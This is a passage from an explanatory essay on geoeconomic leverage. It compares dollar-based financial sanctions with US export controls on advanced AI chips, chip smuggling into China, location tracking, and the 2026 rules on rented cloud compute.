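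The United States supplies on average 22% of the financial services that other countries import. A coalition with its main allies, including the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, supplies 78%. With the paper's averages put into its full formula, a financial cut-off would reduce firms' profits by about 1% if the United States acted alone and about 7% if the coalition did. The coalition has more than six times the power of the United States with only three and a half times the share. Finance makes up only about 5% of spending in this calculation, yet it provides about two-fifths of the coalition's total power over the average country.

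A 7% fall in profits amounts to only about 1.4% of national income, since profits are roughly a fifth of income in the paper's set-up. A government would find that loss painful but could bear it if it cared strongly about what it would otherwise have to give up. The formula leaves out the panic of the first weeks, and Clayton and colleagues note that trouble in basic finance can cause downturns out of proportion to its size.

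The estimate also depends heavily on σ, which the paper takes from earlier research and acknowledges is hard to measure. If σ for finance were actually 3 or more, most American financial power would disappear, according to the paper. But the data combine payments with insurance and asset management, and the paper suggests that control over payments alone is probably tighter than the averages indicate.

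They give no estimate for semiconductors. Their most detailed calculation divides the economy into 45 industries, which is too coarse to isolate advanced chips. A finer calculation would need reliable elasticities for narrow products, less noisy trade data and domestic output figures that most countries don't publish in such detail. Any estimate of the leverage from AI chips therefore relies on a guess at σ, and the table shows how much the estimate changes with that guess.

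### How coercion wears out a chokepoint

Governments can see a threat coming and prepare for it. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, governments restrict the controller's service or subsidise a domestic one before the controller makes its demands. A controller that demands as much as it can leaves the target no better off than refusing would, so the target gains nothing from staying connected. It even loses by doing so, because every local firm that uses the foreign service makes the domestic alternative smaller and less useful.

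Suppose access to a shared foreign payment system is worth 100 a year to a country. Its domestic system is worth 60 if local banks neglect it and 70 if they all use it. A controller that takes everything it can get will demand 40 and leave the country with 60. Knowing this, the country bans the foreign system, so it gets 70 and the controller gets nothing. If the controller could credibly promise never to demand more than 15, the country would stay and keep 85, and both sides would be better off.

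The simplest version of the model also ends with every country cutting itself off and the controller losing all its power, a result the paper describes as stark. The more general version predicts only a tendency in that direction. A payment system is more useful when more banks belong to it, so each country that leaves gives the others less reason to stay. Everyone can end up poorer than if nobody had been able to make threats.

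This is why a controller may gain by limiting its demands. Clayton and colleagues show that a sufficiently modest limit leaves the controller better off than no limit, if others believe in it. They suggest that powerful states may support bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly for this reason. The FATF's published action plans offer similar reassurance. But a promise reassures nobody if the controller can drop it whenever it likes. Clayton and colleagues think that weaker commitment to the old rules, in both Washington and Beijing, may help explain the recent surge in economic threats.

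The model also implies that a state seeking leverage should want its product to be cheap and used everywhere, so that nobody bothers to develop an alternative. The paper uses this logic to explain why China might subsidise its manufacturing exports. An export ban instead encourages alternatives, because it also gives the target's own firms a protected market.

Russia offers some evidence that targets prepare. After Western governments imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia built its own bank messaging system, SPFS. In one dataset, the American-led coalition's share of the financial services Russia bought abroad fell from about 93% to 84%. Russia also spent less on foreign finance overall. Clayton and colleagues calculate that the two changes together would have roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia. They suggest that these preparations partly explain why the much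 harsher financial sanctions after the 2022 invasion had a muted effect. But the data are poor. In another dataset the share is almost unchanged, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

A chokepoint can also survive a good deal of use. In 2010 China held back exports of rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial uses, during a dispute with Japan. In his introduction to *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a book of essays on Farrell and Newman's theory, the political scientist Daniel Drezner writes that this weakened China's power to coerce in the long term. Yet despite sixteen years of warning, other countries had not escaped that power by 2026, when *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) listed Chinese threats over rare earths among its examples of present-day economic leverage.

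### More threats, but not more success

Drezner agrees with Farrell and Newman that controlling a hub makes coercion easier to attempt, but he doubts that the threats succeed more often. A state at the centre of a network needs fewer partners and bears less of the cost than one imposing an ordinary trade embargo, so it will threaten more countries, including its friends.

In his view, success still depends on the same conditions as it did for older kinds of sanctions. The demands must be clear, and the target must have no wealthy friend ready to rescue it. Sanctions also work better when the two sides don't expect another conflict, because a government that expects one will fear that conceding now will weaken it later. The first Trump administration's financial sanctions won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, but its secondary sanctions worked on European allies. States are therefore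 most eager to coerce the countries least likely to give in. If AI leverage follows the same pattern, it will work best on friendly countries that might have accepted the rules anyway.

Drezner also argues that a hub is fragile if a new technology can bypass it, and safer if competitors would have to invest huge sums to enter. AI has layers of both kinds. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, while developers can overtake one another's models within months.

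His account of how hubs arise is less encouraging for anyone hoping to create one. Countries joined the existing networks partly because private organisations had built them and nobody yet thought of them as weapons. Even the US Treasury was slow to see how it could use the dollar. Countries were warier of joining energy and transport networks, where governments were more visibly in charge, and coercion through those networks has seldom worked. AI chips are already seen as instruments of state power, so governments choosing a supplier today have a warning that SWIFT's early members lacked.

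Drezner disagrees with Clayton and colleagues about how much protection a weak alternative provides. Drezner, writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, described efforts to move away from the dollar as "fitful at best and feeble at worst". Clayton and colleagues answer such arguments by saying that an alternative need not rival the dollar. They say another provider with a tenth of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. Russia's experience since 2022 partly supports them, because small Chinese banks kept payments moving after the large ones pulled back.

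But their calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve every new customer at the old price. This is plausible for a payment system, which can add a bank at little cost. A chip factory running at full capacity can't take on a new customer without turning away an existing one, so a rival with a tenth of the chip market may protect a country much less than a rival with a tenth of the payments market.

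## Can a country be kept from advanced AI chips?

Only a few factories can make the processors that frontier models need, so a country refused by one supplier can't simply go to another. This is much of the reason chips appeal to people who want to govern AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using them.

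"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things a developer needs, and concludes that compute is the easiest to control. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data centre with a large power supply. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can measure each chip's performance and add up the total for a data centre. A few companies also dominate several steps of the supply chain, and newcomers need many years and billions of dollars to catch up.

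The table shows four of those steps. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the processors that do most AI work. The shares for fabrication and GPUs come from Sastry and colleagues and are several years old.

| Product | Main suppliers | Share of the market | Home government |
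|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | All of it | Netherlands |
| Advanced chips made for outside customers (10 nanometres and below) | TSMC | About 90% in 2020; Samsung had the rest | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all of it between them | South Korea, United States |
| Data-centre GPUs | Nvidia | Over 90% by 2023 | United States |

Nvidia now faces more competition from chips that its own customers design. Broadcom, which supplies Google's processors, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to *AI chips* by the research institute Epoch AI. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a processor launched in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the measure compares only peak speed and ignores memory and software.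 Google and Broadcom are also American companies, so this competition takes sales from Nvidia without reducing the US government's control.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a company in Shanghai orders a processor that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC will make in Taiwan. The chip never has to enter the United States, but the US Commerce Department can still forbid the sale. It relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools. The department's export-control arm has written several versions of the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), each version covers only particular combinations of goods, destinations, users and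 uses. For the Shanghai order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. TSMC's factory uses American machines to etch and inspect the silicon, and Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with American software. The chip is therefore a "direct product" of American technology, even though all the manufacturing happened in Taiwan.
2. The chip has to be powerful enough to fall under the control. US rules measure this by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800.
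3. The buyer has to be in a country that the rule covers, or have its headquarters in one. China is on the list, so the company could not avoid the rule by ordering through a branch in Singapore.
4. Since all three conditions hold, the seller needs a licence, and the Commerce Department can refuse to grant one.

TSMC obeys the rule because it needs American machines, spare parts and software to keep its factories running. In 2020 Washington applied an earlier version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying what was then its second-largest customer. The legal claim resembles the one behind dollar sanctions, except that a dollar payment passes through New York, while a chip's only link to the United States may be the equipment used to make it.

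The 2024 rule extended controls to high-bandwidth memory and to more of the foreign-made machines that produce advanced chips. This applies American law to more of the business of Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies, and their governments have mixed feelings about it. ASML has told investors to expect about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, where it can still sell older types of machine.

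*Hard Then, Harder Now* examines a precedent, CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. In 1987 American investigators found that Japan's Toshiba and a Norwegian firm had broken the rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, after analysts noticed unusually sophisticated propellers on Soviet submarines. The paper argues that conditions for cooperation were better then than they are now. China threatens most American allies less directly than the Soviet Union did, and they trade with it far more.

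Congress is preparing to push the allies harder on chipmaking equipment. The Match Act would direct US officials to negotiate with them and then to impose the controls on foreign firms directly, Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Foreign toolmakers would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft would have banned this servicing outright.

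### A delivered chip keeps working

A correspondent bank can refuse each new payment, but an export official decides only once, before the chip ships. After that, the buyer can keep using the chip without further approval.

In an example with invented figures, a country has 100,000 advanced chips when its suppliers cut it off. It gets no more, but the ones it has keep working. The rest of the world has 10 million chips and doubles its stock every year.

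| Years after the cut-off | Country's chips | Chips in the rest of the world | Country's stock relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 20 million | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 40 million | 0.25% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 80 million | 0.125% |

The country's relative position halves every year, yet it can do exactly as much computing as before.

The relative decline could be faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate, the country's share of it would fall by 60% each year. Its absolute capacity would also shrink eventually, because AI chips typically last three to six years, by Epoch AI's estimate. The government would still have years to look for replacements.

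The harm from a cut-off depends on what the country wanted the chips for. A tax office that uses a model to sort correspondence would notice nothing for a long time, but a company trying to build a frontier model would fall behind within a year or two. The threat is therefore most frightening to governments that want to compete at the frontier, which are also the most likely to pay for their own chip industry.

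In the inequality C ≤ V − V₀, the value without access (V₀) starts close to the value with access (V), and the gap widens over several years. A government that discounts the future, or expects to leave office before the gap widens, will not concede much. The supplier has the most bargaining power before delivery, when a large order is outstanding. It could keep some of that power by selling in annual instalments, so that the buyer always has another shipment to lose.

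### Chips that report where they are

Engineers could make chips more like bank accounts by building in checks that continue after the sale. The simplest check establishes where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. The server times the reply to work out how far away the chip could be.

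Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and can't be in China. A reply from Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since a congested network could also cause the delay.

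*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded that suppliers could probably verify chips' locations soon, using software alone and at fairly low cost. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, disputes that tracking would work at scale. It also objects that location alone reveals little, because a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second objection seems to me to identify a real limit on tracking, but it doesn't make tracking useless.

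A supplier that learns a customer's chips have moved can refuse that customer's next order, much as a bank can drop a client it no longer trusts.

But the missing chip would still work. To stop it, the supplier would have to build in a licence that shut the chip down unless it received a new code at regular intervals. With monthly codes, the country in the illustration would lose the use of all 100,000 chips within a month of the cut-off. American law is partly ready for this, because the 2024 rule also controls the export of software keys that unlock controlled hardware or renew the right to use it.

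The obstacle is that customers would know about the licence when they bought the chip. A foreign government would see that its hospitals and banks could lose their AI systems on Washington's orders, and it would have a strong reason to buy less capable chips from someone else. Nvidia publicly rejected the idea of a "kill switch" in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit it.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, deals with the location of chips and would not require a way to shut them down remotely. It would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have some means of detecting diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would also accept periodic audits at the customer's site in place of an electronic signal, and would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the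 Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the text, Rehman (2026) sensibly points out that owners can prepare for an audit they know is coming.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its processor-tracking software. By 4 December, Eastland reported, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half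 a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

### How many chips get through

Smuggling, which Sastry and colleagues listed among the risks of controlling compute, has since become a large business. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many advanced chips were smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the quantities they handle,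 which gave a median of about 700,000.

Much of the uncertainty comes from guessing what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's median guess is about 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have caught most of the big operations, the true amount of smuggling is near the bottom of the range.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used a model to extrapolate from known cases and put the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025).

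Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI modelled its dealer estimate on the think tank's work, and the ChinaTalk analyst started from the think tank's figure, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it appears.

Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with smuggling, though the two countries' statistics could also differ for more ordinary reasons.

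On the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, adding about half to what it had bought legally or made itself. They were only about 3% of the world's total, so smuggling helped China a great deal but left it far behind the United States.

The unresolved case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard it is to find out what happened to chips after delivery. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the difference of 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of all the chips in its list of allegations. But its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

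The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected one of its sites. The US Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by mid-November 2026. Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left his country. The company says it has always prioritized compliance, and it has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* in Tom's Hardware.

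Nvidia's "no sell" list is a form of private enforcement, but it differs from enforcement by banks. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records, when Megaspeed had already been a customer for about two years. Nvidia also had far more to lose than a bank dropping a small foreign client, since Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of its hardware. Megaspeed kept the chips it already had after the sales stopped.

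Prosecutors have become more active. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the current administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending it on to China. Singapore has brought charges over 917 servers in a separate case. If courts convict and impose heavy sentences, sellers may start to act on suspicion, as banks learned to do after BNP Paribas was punished.

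### What China makes for itself

China's main substitute for Nvidia's processors is Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei designs the chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the newer ones. The Dutch government has never let ASML send an EUV lithography machine to China, so SMIC has to use older lithography and expose each layer several times to get fine enough patterns, which is slower and produces more defective chips. According to Epoch AI, this limits Huawei to manufacturing processes in the 5 to 7 nanometre class. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip to do so won't arrive until 2030.

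According to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China, most of them versions it had slowed down to comply with export rules. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports.

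Memory currently limits Huawei even more than processors do. Chinese companies stockpiled Samsung's high-bandwidth memory in 2024, before the December rule restricted it, and Chinese manufacturers are still learning to make their own. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

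Nvidia is also getting better at using its memory. In 2026 it gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, and Epoch AI expects this to rise to nine times by 2028. Multiplying this advantage by the gap in memory suggests that Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 (73 × 3) and would produce roughly 100 times as much in 2028 (11 × 9). The memory gap would therefore shrink by a factor of more than six, but the gap in total computing power would only shrink by about half.

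Smuggled memory would make little difference. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei got ten times as much memory from smugglers as from Chinese manufacturers in 2028, it would produce only about a ninth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Lithography is the slowest gap for China to close. ASML needed decades and a network of specialised suppliers to perfect extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Such forecasts are uncertain because China has a large budget for the work and good reason to keep it secret.

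### The chips that Beijing turned away

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default. They now review applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

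The exporter must certify that American customers won't wait longer for their orders and that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, usually by sampling. The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, much as a correspondent bank expects a foreign bank to know its clients. These conditions protect American supply and keep the chips away from prohibited users, but they don't require China or the Chinese buyers to follow any rule about how they develop AI.

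The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips from Taiwan have to pass through the United States for the laboratory tests. The US government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive.

Very few H200 chips had reached China by the summer. In May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, each for up to 75,000 chips. Nvidia had not delivered any, because the companies had pulled back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips and reportedly feared that American agencies could tamper with Nvidia's chips as they passed through the United States. In August Nvidia still described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces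 new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers picked up in the autumn, reaching $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Reuters, cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), reported that several big internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason.

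An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those 600,000 chips would have added roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in by the end of 2025. The Chinese government was delaying them while Chinese companies complained of shortages and other buyers paid smugglers' prices. It apparently considered independence from American suppliers more important than easing the shortage, at least for now.

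Governments behave this way in the model of Clayton and colleagues, where a country restricts a foreign service early so that its own alternative can grow. This behaviour also limits what Washington can achieve by relaxing the controls, because offering access gives it no leverage over a government that would rather do without. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argued in February that H200 sales would help Chinese developers in the short term without weakening China's drive to build its own chips, and the second part of that judgement has held up well.

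### Do the controls bind?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. It gives three reasons. Smuggling undermines the controls. Developers can make up for a hardware shortage with more efficient methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. And countries benefit from AI by using it throughout the economy, where smaller models on ordinary chips are often good enough.

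Others think the controls are working and that Washington should keep them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that even if Huawei multiplied its production by a hundred by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. It also warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes China's low output to American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. It argues that Beijing will create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States sells, so the United States loses little by withholding its own.

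The figures for computing power support the view that the controls bind. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, even counting the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States. Colossus 2 therefore has well over a million H100-equivalents, more than half of what all of China had at the end of 2025.

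Beijing widened this gap by holding up the H200s, so American controls don't account for all of it. But the controls on chipmaking equipment are why China can't simply make the chips it refuses to buy, and that shortage looks likely to last until at least 2028.

Chatham House's use of the word "permanent" is easier to defend. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but disputes how much that matters. The Cold War gives some idea of what to expect. The Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival throughout, even though its economy was bad at absorbing the technology it obtained. China's economy is much better at this. A delay of a few years may be valuable to Washington, but it would not force Beijing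 to accept rules it disliked.

Chips may offer more leverage over countries that have no prospect of making their own. Huawei can't meet demand in China, let alone abroad, so a government that the United States refuses has almost no other supplier. For such a country, the controlled share of supply is close to 100% and the substitutes are poor, the same conditions that made dollar clearing powerful.

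In July 2025, after the United States asked Malaysia to track the Nvidia chips entering the country, Malaysia began requiring permits to export advanced American AI chips or ship them through its territory. It tightened its law at least partly to protect its access to chips, a small example of the kind of response the FATF gets from countries that need dollars. But the law concerned the chips themselves, and complying did not secure Malaysia's access for long. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, because Chinese companies had been renting computing power there.

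## Can rented computing capacity be cut off like a bank account?

Companies that can't legally buy advanced American chips can often rent them. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an early example from the Financial Times. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100 processors under the October 2022 controls, but it could still rent time on them through third parties. The U.S. government came to regard such rentals as a loophole. Rentals also provide leverage that sales do not, because the renter never takes possession of the chip.

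### What the operator can see and stop

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 1,000 processors in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres. The company logs in remotely, uploads its programs and data, and pays by the hour. The operator has a record of who opened the account, who pays and how many processors the company uses. It can end the service within minutes by cancelling the login and giving the machines to another customer.

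In the earlier illustration, a country that owned 100,000 chips kept them all after its suppliers cut it off. If it had rented them, it could have lost access to all of them the same day. In the inequality C ≤ V − V₀, the value without access (V₀) would fall at once instead of over several years, so even a government that cares little about the distant future would have something to lose.

If the Shanghai company has already trained a model and downloaded the weights, it can still run that model after a cut-off on any suitable chips it finds elsewhere. A cut-off does the most harm to a company that is in the middle of training or needs the machines every day to serve its users.

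The operator also sees less than a bank does. A payment message names the payer and the recipient, but an operator may know how many chips a customer is using without knowing what they are computing. In colocation, the operator knows even less, because it provides only the building, power and cooling for servers that its tenants own and may rent to others. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) said that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the servers, and that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators.

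### Accounts that providers have closed

Cloud companies have cut off customers for political reasons, though the best-known cases involved email and storage more than AI. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days, although neither American nor Indian law required it to. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

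Nayara runs one of India's largest refineries, so Microsoft had disrupted an important business in a country that had not joined the sanctions. It had behaved much as cautious banks do, but it reversed its decision quickly, whereas Western banks stayed away from Iran for years after governments lifted sanctions.

A case at the International Criminal Court caused more alarm in Europe. In February 2025, Donald Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never suspended services to the court as a whole, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. This was still a cut-off, but a much narrower one than many accounts suggest.

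A cloud provider can cut off a customer, but this achieves little if a competitor will serve that customer instead. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had investigated using its own business records, without looking at the customer's content. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

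A government can get around that problem by giving every provider the same order. In June 2024 the US Treasury banned American companies from supplying Russia with certain IT services, including cloud services for business-management and design software. The Treasury used sanctions law, which covers services as well as goods. The ban was one of many measures and did not change Russia's policy, but it shows that Washington can order a partial cloud cut-off for a whole country.

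### Who owns the machines

Three American companies received 62% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had about 4%. These figures cover all kinds of rented computing, including ordinary websites and databases.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of Oxford University, found that the big public cloud companies offer the chips used for AI in only about 30 countries. According to figures from this work that the New York Times published, American companies operated 87 of the computing hubs with these chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The count leaves out smaller cloud companies and ignores differences in hub size, so it is a better guide to the choice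 of providers than to the amount of computing power.

Most rented computing capacity is in the United States. Abroad, the US government's control depends on who owns the data centre. It can give orders directly to an American company that owns one in Johor, but its control over a Malaysian-owned one there comes mainly through the American chips inside.

The Nairobi bank needs New York for each new dollar payment, but a Malaysian operator can serve its customers from day to day without help from any American company. It still depends on American companies for the next generation of chips, and the US government now uses that dependence to influence whom the operator serves.

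### From a proposal to a rule

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the United States borrow banks' customer checks and require cloud companies to verify the identity of their largest AI customers. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would set the threshold for these checks high enough to exempt everyone not working on frontier models. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than a ban on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

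In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those training certain large models. It had not finished the rule when Trump took office a year later. In January 2026 it required Chinese buyers of the H200 chip to check their own customers, according to the Federal Register.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 goes much further. In announcing it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access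 To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. The Treasury runs American sanctions and oversees banks' defences against money laundering, which may be why so much of the rule resembles bank regulation.

It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

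### The 12 million threshold

Anyone shipping advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 of these chips. An article in the National Law Review (2026) does the same calculation for newer hardware.

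| Nvidia hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The 758-chip threshold is less than a thousandth of the computing power of the Colossus 2 data centre, but it still leaves room to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million processor-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 758 chips would finish the job in about five months (2,800,000 ÷ 758 ÷ 24 ≈ 154 days). A Chinese company that stayed under the limit could therefore train a model of that size, but not a frontier model of late 2026.

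The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. So ByteDance can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Banks similarly look through a customer's corporate structure to find its real owners.

The chips rented by all the covered customers at a data centre count towards one total. If three Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s there, the total is about 14.2 million TPP and the chip seller needs a licence, even though each company's share is well below the limit.

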